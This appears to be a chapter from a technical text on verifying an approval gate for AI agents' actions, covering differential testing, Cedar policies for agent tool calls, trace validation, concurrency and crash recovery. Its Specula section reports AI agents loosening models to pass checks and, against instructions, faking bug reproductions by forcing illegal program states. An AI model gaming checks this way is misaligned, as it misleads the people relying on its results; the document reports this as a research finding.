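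When the code and the model disagree, someone must work out, as with Zheng and Zhang's counterexamples, whether the code is wrong, the model is wrong or the rules never settled the case. The comparison itself may also be faulty, for example if it treats two lists with the same entries in a different order as unequal.

### Why the harness reuses a few identities

Most of SoundGate's rules are about requests that refer back to earlier ones, such as a retry, a late decision or a submission after a cancellation. A generator that picked identities at random from a million possibilities would hardly ever produce such requests. With 60 picks per trace, fewer than one trace in 500 would repeat an identity.

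Khan used eight runs and six keys, which make 48 identities. With so few, about 26 of 60 random picks in a trace would repeat an earlier identity. Two runs would also often use the same key, a case that a gate that ignores the run would handle incorrectly.

The mix of requests needs similar care. If a quarter of requests were cancellations and another quarter closed a run, only about 14 percent of runs would still be open halfway through a 60-request trace. Most of the remaining requests would then test only the refusal for stopped runs.

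### Why verdicts are not enough

Suppose `cancel` marked a run as cancelled but failed to drop its held effects. Every later verdict would still be correct, because both `submit` and `decide` refuse anything from a cancelled run, so a harness that compared only verdicts would never find the fault. A harness that also compared the pending records would find it the first time it cancelled a run with a held effect.

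The leftover entry uses memory and leaves the check in `decide` as the only thing that prevents a late approval from releasing the effect. A developer who later removed that check as redundant would introduce a serious defect.

Other faults change a verdict, but only much later. If cancelling run A also dropped a held refund in run B, the verdicts would differ only when someone decided on B's refund or the agent resubmitted it with the approval flag off. In a random trace, that might happen 40 requests later or not at all. Comparing the records after every request identifies the cancellation as the cause.

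The harness has to extract comparable records from the code, and it cannot detect faults in anything those records leave out. If the comparison ignored the details SoundGate stores with each held effect, the code could store the wrong details and still pass the test, as long as its verdicts were correct.

### SoundGate's random and exhaustive runs

In the random run, Khan sent 12 million requests in 200,000 traces and found no disagreement between the code and the model in the final version. This limits how often the two can plausibly disagree on requests generated in the same way, but doesn't rule it out. The formula for counting the gate's states gives about 3 × 10²⁹ combinations of records for eight runs and six keys, and 12 million requests can reach only a tiny fraction of them.

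He therefore added an exhaustive check with two runs and two keys, which allow only 729 states. In each state there are 20 possible requests:

| Request | Choices | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Submit | 4 identities, approval flag on or off | 8 |
| Decide | 4 identities, yes or no | 8 |
| Cancel | 2 runs | 2 |
| Close | 2 runs | 2 |

The harness tried all 20 requests in all 729 states, which makes 14,580 comparisons, and the code and the model agreed in every one.

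The deployed code and the model start with the same empty records, and every possible request keeps their records equal and produces equal verdicts. These are the main conditions of a forward simulation, checked case by case instead of proved. For two runs and two keys, the code and the model therefore agree on request sequences of any length.

That conclusion assumes that the gate's behaviour depends only on its five collections of records. But a hash map also has an internal layout, which can depend on the order of earlier insertions and deletions. If a bug made the gate's behaviour depend on that layout, two gates with equal records could behave differently, and the exhaustive check might test only the one that works. Khan partly covered this possibility by also running every sequence of up to five requests, including 3.2 million (20⁵) of length five. These sequences reach the same records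 in many different ways, and he again found no disagreement.

The random run is still useful because some faults appear only with more than two keys. For instance, if closing a run deleted at most two of its records, the exhaustive check would pass, but the random run, with six keys per run, would expose the fault quickly. The random run's larger collections also have to grow as entries arrive, which the exhaustive check barely tests with only four identities.

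### Planting faults to test the harness

A harness that compared nothing would also report zero disagreements. *Mutation analysis* tests for this by planting a fault in the code to create a *mutant*, then checking whether the harness reports a disagreement. Yang and colleagues did something similar to a model when they removed their protocol's rules and confirmed that TLC found violations.

Khan made five mutants of the gate. One swaps the release and reject verdicts, and one reverses the check for duplicates. The others weaken the check for stopped runs by changing "cancelled or closed" to "cancelled and closed", which lets through a run that is only cancelled. The exhaustive harness caught four. A separate concurrency test caught the fifth, which alters a check that requests sent one at a time can never reach.

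These four faults are easy to catch. With the duplicate check reversed, the gate refuses the first submission of every effect, so a single request exposes the fault. Exposing a weakened check in `submit` takes two requests, a cancellation and a submission. None of the four needs a second run or a second key, so a harness with one run and one key should catch them all, and it would have only 9 states and 54 comparisons. The result shows that the harness compares verdicts, but not that it can find faults involving several runs.

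A developer could draw harder mutants from SoundGate's own history, for example by storing held effects by key alone or removing the rule that a resubmitted effect stays held. Deleting the line that drops held effects on cancellation would test whether the harness compares records as well as verdicts. Khan acknowledges that the five mutants target the main decision points and do not represent every possible fault.

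Mutation testing, however many mutants it uses, doesn't cover mistakes that the code and the model share. It changes only the code, so that the two disagree. If both contain the same mistake, they agree and the harness passes.

### The harness runs a copy of the proved model

SoundGate's harness compares the gate with ordinary code in which Khan rewrote the model's steps by hand. It can't run the Verus model itself because Verus removes `spec` functions before compilation.

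This adds a link to the argument:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The Verus model has the four properties | Machine-checked proof |
| The executable copy matches the Verus model | Transcription by hand |
| The Rust gate matches the executable copy | Tests |

The tests would miss a mistake that the copy and the gate share but the Verus model does not. For example, if both let a closed run submit new effects, every comparison would pass, and the proof would still hold for the model, which does not allow them. A mistake in the copy alone is less dangerous, because the copy would disagree with the gate and the tests would fail. Shared mistakes are plausible because one person wrote all three versions, and wrote the model to mirror the Rust code line by line.

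The model is small enough that a reviewer can compare the copy directly against it. It would be better to write the copy as an ordinary Verus function and prove that it always returns what the `spec` function defines. This should be much easier than proving the same of the deployed gate, because a test program can use simple, slow data structures that Verus handles well.

Agreement between two versions is weaker evidence when neither has been proved correct. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) compares a Python monitor that enforces rules on an agent with a second version, written in the policy language Rego, that auditors can run themselves. The two gave the same verdicts on all 720 recorded conversations. An auditor can therefore probably reproduce the monitor's verdicts with the Rego version, but the test would not reveal a mistake if the developers misread a rule the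 same way in both versions.

### Cedar: testing against the proved model itself

Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), avoids the hand-made copy. Its developers wrote the model in Lean, so the function they proved theorems about also supplies the expected answers in the tests.

A Cedar policy either permits or forbids a kind of request. These two illustrative policies are about refunds:

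```
permit (principal, action == Action::"Refund", resource)
when { context.amount < 500 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"Refund", resource)
when { context.orderAgeDays > 90 };
```

Cedar allows a request if at least one `permit` policy applies and no `forbid` policy does. Here it would allow a $200 refund on a 30-day-old order and deny the same refund on a 100-day-old one. It would deny a $600 refund whatever the order's age, because no policy permits it.

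Cedar has three main components. The evaluator works out whether a policy's conditions hold, the authorizer combines the results into a decision, and the validator checks policies for type errors before anyone uses them. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, give the size of each in lines of code:

| | Lean model | Lean proofs | Rust production code |
|---|---|---|---|
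| Evaluator and authorizer | 897 | 347 | 4,877 |
| Validator | 532 | 4,686 | 6,702 |
| Sets and maps | 244 | 681 | None |
| Parser | None | None | 4,114 |
| Total | 1,673 | 5,714 | 15,693 |

The model is much smaller than the deployed code because it leaves out optimisations and detailed error messages. The proofs show, among other things, that a `forbid` always overrides a `permit`, that the order of the policies never changes the decision, and that a policy the validator accepts never causes a type error. This last proof is by far the longest and took 18 person-days, according to AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development*.

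Agenra and LeanGuard compile their Lean models and deploy them directly. Disselkoen and colleagues decided against this at AWS because few developers know Lean, it has fewer libraries, and faults in the generated C code would be hard to trace. They also judged in 2024 that tools for proving Rust code correct were not ready for a project of this kind.

Cedar's engine keeps no records between requests, so each test is a single request with its policies and data, and the harness only has to compare the answers. In this respect Cedar is simpler to test than SoundGate, but its inputs are much more complicated.

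### Generating useful policies

Disselkoen and colleagues first generate a schema, which lists the types of users, resources and actions, then data that fits the schema, and finally policies and requests that refer to that data. If the policies, data and requests were generated independently, most policies would refer to users or attributes that do not exist, and the tests would mainly exercise error handling.

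Well-typed policies rarely trigger errors, so a second generator produces policies with conditions that may be badly typed. The team hoped that this generator could eventually replace the first, because the testing tool favours inputs that reach new code and so might steer it towards well-typed conditions as well. But the first generator, which is schema-based, reached more of the core logic and found bugs faster, so the team kept both.

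The schema-based generator had another weakness that full line coverage did not reveal. In a typical run, 35.5 percent of the conditions were simply "true" or "false", so about a third of the policies tested very little. The team added a generator for expressions of every type, not just true-or-false conditions, which reduced these constants to 9.7 percent of the true-or-false expressions. A developer testing a gate like SoundGate could similarly count how often each rule produced the verdict.

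The speed of the model also limits how many tests can run overnight. Cedar's first model was written in Dafny. In *A Lean Formalization of Cedar*, Shah measured about 3.3 milliseconds per test for the Dafny version and 4 to 5 microseconds for the Lean version, which makes the Lean version roughly 700 to 800 times faster. It is also slightly faster than the production code it checks.

### What Cedar's tests found and missed

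Work on the proofs uncovered four bugs, all in the validator, and testing uncovered 21 more. Only 10 of the 21 came from comparing the Rust code with the Lean model. The other 11 came from *property-based testing*, which checks the Rust code against a general rule instead of a model. For example, printing a policy as text and reading it back should give the same policy. Property-based testing is useful for the parser, which has no Lean model.

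The 10 disagreements show why classification is necessary. In their list of bugs, Disselkoen and colleagues clearly attribute two to the Rust code and one to the Lean model, which wrongly rejected a valid way of writing an internet address. They describe the other seven only as differences. In one of these, the code and the model measured the length of a string in different units, such as bytes and characters. Neither was obviously wrong, and the team eventually removed the feature from the language because it would have confused users.

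The team also lists nine bugs that its tests missed:

| Reason | Missed bugs |
|---|---|
| The generators could produce the input only rarely or not at all | 3 |
| The tests did not systematically include malformed text | 3 |
| The tests did not call the affected function | 3 |

One bug in the first group affected the operator `in`, which can test whether a user belongs to a group. An error there can change an authorization decision, and the bug remained even though the Lean model and a harness to compare it with the Rust code existed. Another bug made the validator run forever on certain inputs. Random tests were extremely unlikely to produce such an input, but Lean requires a proof that every recursive function finishes, and trying to write that proof exposed the bug.

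By 2024, the team was running each test for six hours a day on four virtual processors. Pant (2026), in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*, puts the total at about 100 million comparisons a night. AWS does not release a version of Cedar until its model, proofs and differential tests are up to date, and Pant adds that the model and the Rust code must agree. He notes that the tests check a sample of inputs and do not prove that the code always matches the model.

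The harness saves a reduced set of the generated inputs with each version, and developers rerun them whenever they change the code. These tests caught mistakes in a new version of wildcard matching before the nightly run would have found them.

### How Cedar governs agents' tool calls

Cedar was not designed specifically for AI agents, but it now controls what they may do in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running them. The feature is called Policy, and AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced its full release in March. A component called the Gateway sits between the agent and its tools and handles each call in four steps:

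1. The agent sends the Gateway a tool call through MCP.
2. The Gateway presents the call to Cedar as a request, with the user as principal, the tool as action and the tool's arguments as context.
3. Cedar evaluates the policies and returns "allow" or "deny".
4. The Gateway passes the call to the tool only if Cedar allowed it.

The Gateway blocks every call if it has no policies. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a customer's membership tier can come from a signed login token, which the language model cannot alter. The refund amount comes from the language model's own tool call. A policy can therefore cap the amount reliably, but the amount alone doesn't show whether the customer is owed that refund.

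The Gateway also hides tools that the policies would deny whatever the arguments. When the agent requests the list of tools, Cedar identifies these tools and the Gateway leaves them out.

Cedar's tests and proofs support step 3, but they do not show that the policies are the right ones. AgentCore checks the policies separately by translating them into logical formulas and using automated reasoning to look for mistakes. In one of AWS's examples, one policy permits refunds below $100 for gold customers and another forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers, so together they block every refund for gold customers. This resembles the specifications that are true but useless, and AgentCore refuses to attach such a set of policies until the author fixes it.

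The same analysis can compare two versions of a policy. In another example, a discount policy excluded limited-edition products, and a new version excluded them only in orders of more than 200 units. The added condition makes the policy more permissive, although it looks stricter, because an order for 73 limited-edition units now gets the discount.

Language models increasingly write these policies too. AgentCore can translate plain English into Cedar and check the result. AWS Greenlight, a service in preview since December 2026, drafts policies from a company's procedures and records of past tool calls. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) reports that teams can see which recorded calls a new policy would block before accepting it.

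An operator can also try policies on live traffic without enforcing them. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes two LOG_ONLY settings. One applies to a single policy and leaves the others in force. The other applies to the whole policy engine, so the Gateway blocks nothing, even if every policy is active. An auditor who finds policies attached to a Gateway should therefore check both settings.

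Cedar is easy to analyse because it keeps no memory of earlier requests, but for the same reason it cannot express SoundGate's rules on its own. It gives a repeated refund request the same answer as the first, so it cannot refuse the repeat as a duplicate. InfoQ (2026) describes Dogwood, a newer policy language that adds conditions about earlier actions. AgentCore now also accepts Dogwood policies. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, these can require an approval before a transfer, limit how often an agent uses a tool, or keep total spending within a budget.

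AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that a Dogwood rule has access only to the history of its own session. A limit of one refund per session would therefore not stop a second refund in a new session. SoundGate's duplicate check is similarly limited to one run.

History also makes the engine harder to test. Cedar's harness can check each request separately, but a fault in a Dogwood rule may appear only after a particular sequence of calls, such as an approval, a failed transfer and a retry. A conformance test for Dogwood would have to generate whole sessions and compare the recorded history after every call, much as Khan's harness does for SoundGate.

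## Checking recorded executions and keeping model and code in step

Khan's harness sends the gate one request at a time and reads all its records before sending the next. A gate built into an agent framework may not allow this. Its requests come from the framework's scheduler, from timers and from people clicking Approve, and a test program cannot choose their order. The alternative is to let the system run, record what the gate did, and check afterwards whether the model permits that sequence of steps. This is *trace validation*. Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications*, describe how to do it with TLC:

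1. Add a logging call wherever the code completes a step of the model. In a gate, this is the point where it has updated its records but still holds the lock.
2. In each log line, write the name of the model's action, its arguments and the changes to the records, with a timestamp.
3. Merge the logs of all processes in order of time.
4. Write a trace specification, a version of the model in which an action can happen only if it matches the current line of the log.
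5. Run TLC on it. If some path through the model uses up every line, TLC accepts the log.

For the gate sketch, the fourth step would turn `Decide` into this:

```
TraceDecide ==
  /\ line <= Len(Log)
  /\ Log[line].action = "decide"
  /\ Decide(Log[line].run, Log[line].key, Log[line].approved)
  /\ line' = line + 1
```

Developers don't have to log everything, because TLC tries every possible value for whatever is missing, but each omission can make the search larger. Cirstea and colleagues tested this on a 90-event log from a commit protocol with 16 participants. With all variables and actions in the log, TLC explored 91 states. With only the action names, its usual breadth-first search had not finished after an hour. A depth-first search, which can stop at the first path that fits the log, explored about 557,000 states.

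### A log with a missing event

Suppose a gate handles five events, and its log contains only four of them:

| | Event | Verdict | In the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Submit `email:17` in run A, approval off | Released | Yes |
| 2 | Submit `refund:17` in run A, approval needed | Held | No |
| 3 | Decide on `refund:17`: yes | Released | Yes |
| 4 | Cancel run B | None needed | Yes |
| 5 | Close run A | None needed | Yes |

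This gap could easily occur in practice. SoundGate can keep a log to restore its records after a crash, and a developer might reuse that log for trace validation. But Khan deliberately leaves undecided holds out of the log, because losing a hold does not release the effect and the agent can submit it again.

TLC matches the first line and adds the e-mail to `released`. The next line is the approval, but `Decide` requires the refund to be in `pending`, which is empty in the model, so the search stops after matching one line of four. TLC can't give a counterexample, since no single path explains the failure, but it can show the longest path that matched. The developer then has to work out whether the log is incomplete or the gate really released a refund that nobody had submitted. In this case the log is missing the hold, and the fix is to record it.

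The developer could instead let the trace specification insert an unlogged submission before any decision. TLC would then insert a submission of the refund with the approval flag on, since no other step adds to `pending`, and would accept all four lines. But the check would also miss a faulty gate that accepted approvals for refunds nobody had submitted.

Leaving action names out of the log would weaken the check further. If the third event recorded only that `released` now contains `refund:17`, TLC could match it to a submission with the approval flag off, and would accept the log with no hold and no decision. A gate that released held refunds without waiting for the approver would produce the same log, so the check would miss a violation of property 1.

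TLC can also reject the log of a correct gate. When an agent resubmits a held effect, the gate changes nothing. If the code logs the retry as a submission, no step of the model matches it, because the sketch's `Submit` excludes pending identities. The code should log it as "no change" instead. Cirstea and colleagues found mismatches in every system they examined, some harmless like this one and some real errors. In one of the errors, a program counted "prepared" messages without recording who had sent them, so it could count a resent message twice and commit too early.

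### Two directions of conformance

Trace validation tests whether the model permits everything the code does. Davis (2025), in *Conformance Checking at MongoDB*, contrasts this with testing whether the code can do everything the model permits. For that, a program generates paths through the model and turns each into a test that makes the code follow the same path.

A gate that refuses every action would pass trace validation and satisfy a refinement proof, but it would fail the first generated test that requires an approved refund to go through. Correct code may also fail some generated tests, because it need not do everything the model permits.

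Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer tried trace validation on the MongoDB database server and test generation on a separate product that synchronised data between mobile devices (*eXtreme Modelling in Practice*, 2020).

The trace validation failed. The team chose a 345-line TLA+ specification of how servers learn which writes a majority of them have copied. They added logging to the server and ran 423 existing tests, which produced 42,262 events. Of these tests, 120 failed because they were incompatible with the logging. The logging code waited for the next millisecond before writing each event to keep the events in a strict order, which slowed the program under test.

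According to Davis, the team took a month to get a consistent snapshot of one server's state. After ten weeks, the logs had never matched the specification. The team had known from the start that the specification replaced the old leader with the new one in a single step, whereas in the real system the old leader steps down first. They tried to hide the difference in the script that converted the logs, and later concluded that they should have made the specification more realistic. They stopped because most of the work applied only to that specification, so the next one would have taken nearly as much work.

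Test generation worked well. Hirschhorn spent two weeks translating the rules for merging conflicting edits to an array, about 1,000 lines of C++, into TLA+. TLC crashed on one combination of edits because the algorithm itself looped forever, and the C++ code had the same bug. He then limited the model to three participants, each making one edit to a three-element array. This gave 4,913 possible behaviours, and a program wrote a test for each.

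| Tests | Branches of the merge code covered |
|---|---|
| Handwritten | 21% |
| Millions of runs with a fuzzer | 92% |
| Generated from the model | 100% |

The merge rules always give the same result for the same edits, so a test can force the code down a chosen path. This is much harder for a database server, which may elect a new leader at any moment. SoundGate's core resembles the merge rules, and Khan's exhaustive comparison effectively generates tests from the whole two-run, two-key model.

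Davis still considers trace validation worthwhile. If he started again, he would begin with a specification that matched the code, fix each discrepancy immediately, and log events that are easy to observe, such as network messages.

He also co-authored *OmniLink* (Hackett, Wrench and colleagues, 2026), which presents a newer method that avoids snapshots. It logs when each call started and ended and what it returned. TLC then looks for an order of the calls that fits both the times and the model. The researchers used this method to check WiredTiger, MongoDB's storage engine of about 130,000 lines, against an existing TLA+ specification. They added 265 lines to the specification and changed two existing ones. The check exposed two mistakes, both in the specification. One was an assumption that transactions commit in the order of their timestamps, which WiredTiger does not require.

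Hackett and colleagues also found a previously unknown bug in a search tree that already had a formal proof of correctness. A lookup could return an answer from a version of the tree that should not yet have been visible.

### Tracing Rust contracts in test builds

Maric (2025), in *Yet more code conformance checking*, describes what can happen without such checks. He uses TLA+ to verify smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) for DFINITY's Internet Computer. He found a bug potentially worth millions to an attacker in a contract for a Bitcoin-backed token. The developers fixed it, and he verified the model and reviewed it with the lead engineer. A couple of weeks later, someone accidentally reintroduced a variation of the bug while adding a feature. The model was still correct, but nobody was comparing it with the code any more. A manual security review caught the bug at the last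 minute.

Maric then added logging macros to the Rust code of the contracts that govern the platform. The macros are active only in test builds, so they add no overhead in production. They record the contract's state before and after each step, and when a test ends, the Apalache model checker checks each step separately against the model. Checking steps separately suits tests that start from a prepared state instead of an empty one, and the log doesn't have to include what the rest of the system did between steps.

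The method is also more lenient. In the five-event example, the state recorded just before the approval would already contain the held refund, so the approval would pass even though the log never showed how the refund got there. A bug that put it there would go undetected. Maric acknowledges that the method is unsound and calls it "best-effort". It is also slow, because Apalache restarts for every recorded step, but it is just fast enough to run automatically with the other tests.

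### AI agents that write the model from the code

MongoDB and DFINITY relied on people to write the models. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives the whole job to AI agents. The agents read a program's code, documentation and bug reports, infer the invariants it should satisfy, and write a TLA+ model. They then add logging to the code, run it, and repair the model or the logging until TLC accepts the logs. TLC then searches the model for violations of the invariants, and the agents try to reproduce each one in the real program, for example by inserting delays that force events into the order that triggers the violation.

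Specula found 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems, including MongoDB, and 207 of them were new. Cheng and colleagues reported 89 to the developers, who have confirmed 68 and fixed 24. One of the bugs was a deadlock that had been in a GCC library for about five years. Checking a system took a median of 3.7 hours and cost a median of $57. On five of the systems, Specula found 62 bugs with Claude Opus 4.8, whereas the same language model with ordinary TLA+ tools found three.

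Trace validation alone would not have been enough, because an agent can pass it by making the model too permissive. At the extreme, a model in which any record can change at any time accepts every execution log. Agents tended to write less extreme versions of such a model. In a model of Kudu, a database that keeps copies of a log on several servers, an agent made each follower overwrite the end of its log whenever a message arrived from the leader. This matched the recorded runs, but the real code overwrites entries only if they conflict.

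Trace validation rejects a model that permits too little, but loosening the model to pass can introduce harmful states, which model checking can detect. In the Kudu model, TLC found that a delayed message could delete an entry the servers had already committed, which violated an invariant.

However, model checking can only reject extra behaviour that violates an invariant. For example, without the release counter for property 3, a model that allowed second releases would pass model checking and then accept the log of a gate that paid a refund twice.

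The invariants may also be wrong. Specula cites the program's own code or comments as evidence for about 87 percent of its invariants, so an agent could mistake a design error for intended behaviour. It is safer to take a gate's properties from what an operator expects Reject to do, as Khan does.

Reproducing each violation in the code guards against false alarms, but agents can cheat at this step too. With the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, 39 false bugs reached this stage. In six cases, the agent "reproduced" the bug by putting the running program into an illegal state, even though its instructions forbade this. Cheng and colleagues saw no such cheating with Opus 4.8.

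### What to rerun after a change

Each kind of change calls for different checks:

| What changed | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| The gate's code | Regression tests, and the comparison with the model or trace validation |
| A rule in the model | Model checking, reachability checks and proofs, then every check that compares the code with the model |
| A safety property | Model checking and proofs, after confirming that a faulty model would violate the property |
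| The policy, such as which tools need approval | Policy analysis and a replay of recorded calls; also the code checks if the policy is part of the code |
| The surrounding framework or the logging | Trace validation |

Teams are more likely to keep model and code in step if the checks run automatically. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) describes adding model checking and trace validation to the automatic tests for the software behind Microsoft's Azure Confidential Ledger. The team found six subtle bugs before they could affect production.

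Drift between model and code is hard to notice because every existing check may still pass. Suppose a developer adds a *reopen* request to SoundGate that removes a run from the closed runs. Closing a run deletes its released records, so a retry after reopening could pay the same refund twice. The proofs would still succeed because the model has no *reopen* request. Khan expects his harness to catch future drift, but it would not test *reopen* because it sends only submit, decide, cancel and close requests.

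The developer might also add *reopen* to the harness's copy of the model and forget the TLA+ and Verus versions. The tests would then pass even though nobody had proved the new rule safe. The developer can guard against this by making the build fail if the gate accepts a kind of request that any version of the model lacks.

Trace validation against the TLA+ model would catch the mistake if any test reopened a run and then submitted an effect. Even if the log did not record the *reopen*, TLC would reject it at the later release, because the model does not allow a release from a closed run.

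Even if no test does this, production logs might. Silaş and Crăciun (2026), in *Monitoring and Verification of Multitenant Kubernetes Clusters using TLA+ Trace Checking*, check batches of audit logs from a running server cluster against TLA+ rules about which team may access what. Their specification accepts a forbidden event, raises an alert and continues, because the event has already happened and later ones still need checking. For a gate, such an alert would come too late to stop the first duplicate refund, but it would show the operator that the code no longer matched the model.

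## Checking concurrency, crashes and malformed input

Khan's conformance harness calls the gate's Rust functions one at a time, with well-formed requests, in a process that never stops partway through. By contrast, the running server handles each connection in its own thread, can lose power before it replies, and receives requests as lines of JSON text that may be damaged or malicious.

### How Loom explores thread schedules

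Without the server's lock, two threads could both check the released records before either had updated them, and the same refund would go out twice. Four of the six ways to interleave the two checks and two updates cause this double refund. An ordinary test might never trigger it, because each thread usually finishes its two steps before the other starts.

Loom, a testing library for Rust, runs a small test program repeatedly with a different thread schedule each time, until it has covered every schedule that can affect the result. The test has to use Loom's replacements for Rust's standard locks and threads, because Loom cannot track or control the standard ones. The number of schedules grows exponentially with the number of threads, so Loom limits the number of threads in a test.

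SoundGate's core contains no locks of its own and relies on the server's single lock, a mutex. In each of Khan's three Loom models, two threads compete for such a mutex. After every schedule, the test checks the three-part invariant and some facts about the verdicts:

- When two decisions about one held effect race, exactly one returns "release" and the gate refuses the other as a duplicate.
- When a cancellation races with a resubmission from a leftover thread, the cancellation always stops the effect.
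- When two runs use the same key, neither run causes a refusal in the other.

All three models passed. TLC also tried requests in every order, but the model it checked defines each request as a single step. Loom ran the real Rust code, though with only two threads and a few requests.

Loom probably added little for this gate. The functions that change the gate's records require exclusive access to it, and Rust's compiler rejects safe code in which two threads could call them at once without a lock. If each call holds the mutex from start to finish, two calls must run one after the other, in either order. The exhaustive conformance check had already covered both orders for two runs and two keys.

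Loom is more useful when one operation takes several separate steps. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes such a case in ShardStore, a storage program of over 40,000 lines of Rust for Amazon S3. One background task had written new data to disk but had not yet saved a pointer to it. A second task found the data without a pointer and discarded it. Loom exposed the fault before the change reached code review. But even a small test of the whole system involved tens of thousands of steps, too many for Loom, so the team wrote another tool, Shuttle, which tries schedules at random.

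### A planted fault that Loom should not have caught

Khan reports that Loom caught the fifth planted fault, the one that the exhaustive harness missed. It weakens a check inside `decide`. Based on his description, the function works roughly like this:

```
match pending.remove(id) {
    None => refuse,
    Some(_) if run_cancelled || run_closed => refuse,
    Some(_) => record the answer,
}
```

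The planted fault changes "or" (`||`) to "and" (`&&`) in the second case, so the gate would accept a decision about a run that someone had cancelled but not closed. Sequential tests miss the fault because cancelling a run also drops its held effects, so a later decision stops at the first case. According to Khan, the weakened check matters only when a decision races with a cancellation.

This is hard to reconcile with the mutex, which leaves only two possible orders:

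| Order | What the decision finds | Does the fault change the verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Decide, then cancel | A held effect in an open run | No, because the run is neither cancelled nor closed |
| Cancel, then decide | No held effect | No, because the function stops at the first case |

Khan does not explain how Loom could reach a third outcome. The Loom test may split a decision into two locked steps, allowing a cancellation between them. If the server did the same, the TLA+ model, which treats a decision as one step, would be wrong. The test might instead start from a state that the gate cannot reach, with a held effect in a cancelled run. The reported catch could also be a mistake.

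Running the Loom test on the faulty gate would settle the question, because Loom can save the failing schedule and log every thread switch. For now, the mutation result is best counted as four out of five. If the second check is unreachable, no behavioural test could distinguish the altered gate from the original.

### Where the Kani attempt got stuck

A Loom test uses specific requests, such as a decision about `refund:17`, whereas Kani treats the inputs as unknowns. Delmas, Hassan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Kani* that the tool translates a Rust program into a logical formula, and a solver then looks for any input that would violate an assertion. Kani copies a loop's body up to a fixed number of times and reports when that number was too small.

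The copies can make the formula enormous. Delmas and colleagues describe a function with one short loop that finds the greatest common divisor of two 64-bit numbers. The loop can run 93 times, and Kani had not finished checking it after an hour. SoundGate stores its records in hash maps and hash sets, whose internal code also has loops. Khan's attempt to check the deployed gate with Kani failed because Kani had to copy those loops.

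Kani can avoid the copying if the developer writes a *contract*, a statement of what a loop or function guarantees. With contracts, the divisor check took 0.54 seconds. It proved only that the result is positive, because the solver could not handle the stronger claim that the result divides both numbers. Contracts for Rust's collections would serve the same purpose as the descriptions that a Verus proof of the gate needs.

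Existing work on the standard library does not yet fill this gap. Kani checks more than 16,000 small test programs there on every code change, but these checks are meant to rule out undefined behaviour, such as invalid memory access. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* distinguishes that goal from full correctness. A map could pass the checks and still return the wrong entry. Kani also could not have replaced Loom, because its *Getting started* page lists concurrency as an unsupported Rust feature.

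### Which records must survive a crash

By default, SoundGate keeps its records in memory, so a crash erases them. How much harm this does depends on the record:

| Lost record | What can happen after the restart |
|---|---|
| Held refund | The agent submits it again, and the gate holds it again |
| Release | A retry gets a second release, and the customer receives two refunds |
| Rejection | The refund comes up for approval again, and someone may approve it |
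| Cancellation | A leftover thread's submission goes through |

If a crash erases the gate's record of a hold, the refund is not released, and an approval that arrives after the crash has no effect until the agent resubmits the request. The resubmission must have its approval flag on, because the gate no longer has a record of the hold and would release the refund if the flag were off. Before the crash, the gate would have kept holding the refund even with the flag off.

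The TLA+ sketch can include this loss as one more step:

```
Crash ==
  /\ pending' = {}
  /\ UNCHANGED <<released, rejected, cancelled, closed>>
```

The step preserves the invariant for the same reason that `Cancel` does. It assumes that the other four collections survive, and for that SoundGate has an optional *write-ahead log*. The server handles a request that changes those collections as follows:

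1. Work out the verdict.
2. Append a record of it to the log file.
3. Call `fsync`, which makes the operating system put the record on disk.
4. Send the reply.

After a crash, the server rebuilds its records from the log before it accepts any connection. In Khan's test, replaying a log of 1.7 million records took 1.7 to 3.3 seconds.

Step 3 matters because the operating system first keeps written data in memory, where a power failure can erase it. Jepsen's *NATS 2.12.1* (2025) reports that NATS, a messaging system, by default called `fsync` once every two minutes and acknowledged messages without waiting for it. A single power failure, combined with a paused process or a network fault, could make it lose messages it had already acknowledged. A gate that replied too early could similarly lose its record of a release.

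If SoundGate crashes before step 3 finishes, the release may be lost, but the tool has received no reply and has not acted, so a retry is safe. If it crashes between steps 3 and 4, the release is on disk but the tool never receives the reply. The gate then refuses the retry as a duplicate, and the customer never gets an approved refund. Khan treats this as safe, and no second refund can occur. But the word "duplicate" wrongly suggests that the first refund went through, so someone would have to compare the gate's log with the payment service's records.

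### The torn last record

A crash during step 2 can leave half a record at the end of the log. On restart, SoundGate skips an unreadable last record with a warning, since nobody can have received a reply for it. If an earlier record is unreadable, SoundGate will not start, because that record might be of a release that someone acted on.

Khan argues that a crash can damage only the last record, the one that `fsync` has not yet covered. This holds when the server writes one record at a time. But to save time, the server by default writes up to 512 records before each `fsync`, and a crash then leaves the whole last batch uncovered. With 128 clients, a batch averaged 116 records, or roughly 7 kilobytes judging by the size of his recovery test, which is more than the 4 kilobytes an operating system typically handles as one page. Synadia, the company behind NATS, notes that the operating system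 may merge or reorder writes before they reach the disk, so the end of a batch could survive while its beginning is lost.

SoundGate would then find damage in the middle of the log and refuse to start. No release that anyone acted on would be lost, because the server had not replied to any request in that batch. But an operator might have to repair the log by hand after an ordinary power cut, which Khan argues cannot happen.

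Recovery must also remove a damaged last record, not just skip it. Otherwise the gate could append the next release to the fragment, making one unreadable line. After a second crash, recovery might skip that line too and lose the record of a release that a tool had acted on. A test needs two crashes in a row to find this bug.

### What the restart tests can show

Khan gives his argument about the log as a proof sketch, and no program has checked it. He supports it with tests in which he killed the server mid-operation and restarted it. Afterwards, the gate rejected a retry of an effect it had already released, rejected a late submission from a cancelled run, and released new work normally.

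These tests check how the server replays the log, but they barely test its use of `fsync`. Killing a process leaves the operating system running, with the written data still in its memory. The restarted server would find every record even if the old one had never called `fsync`. Only a real or simulated power failure can expose that mistake.

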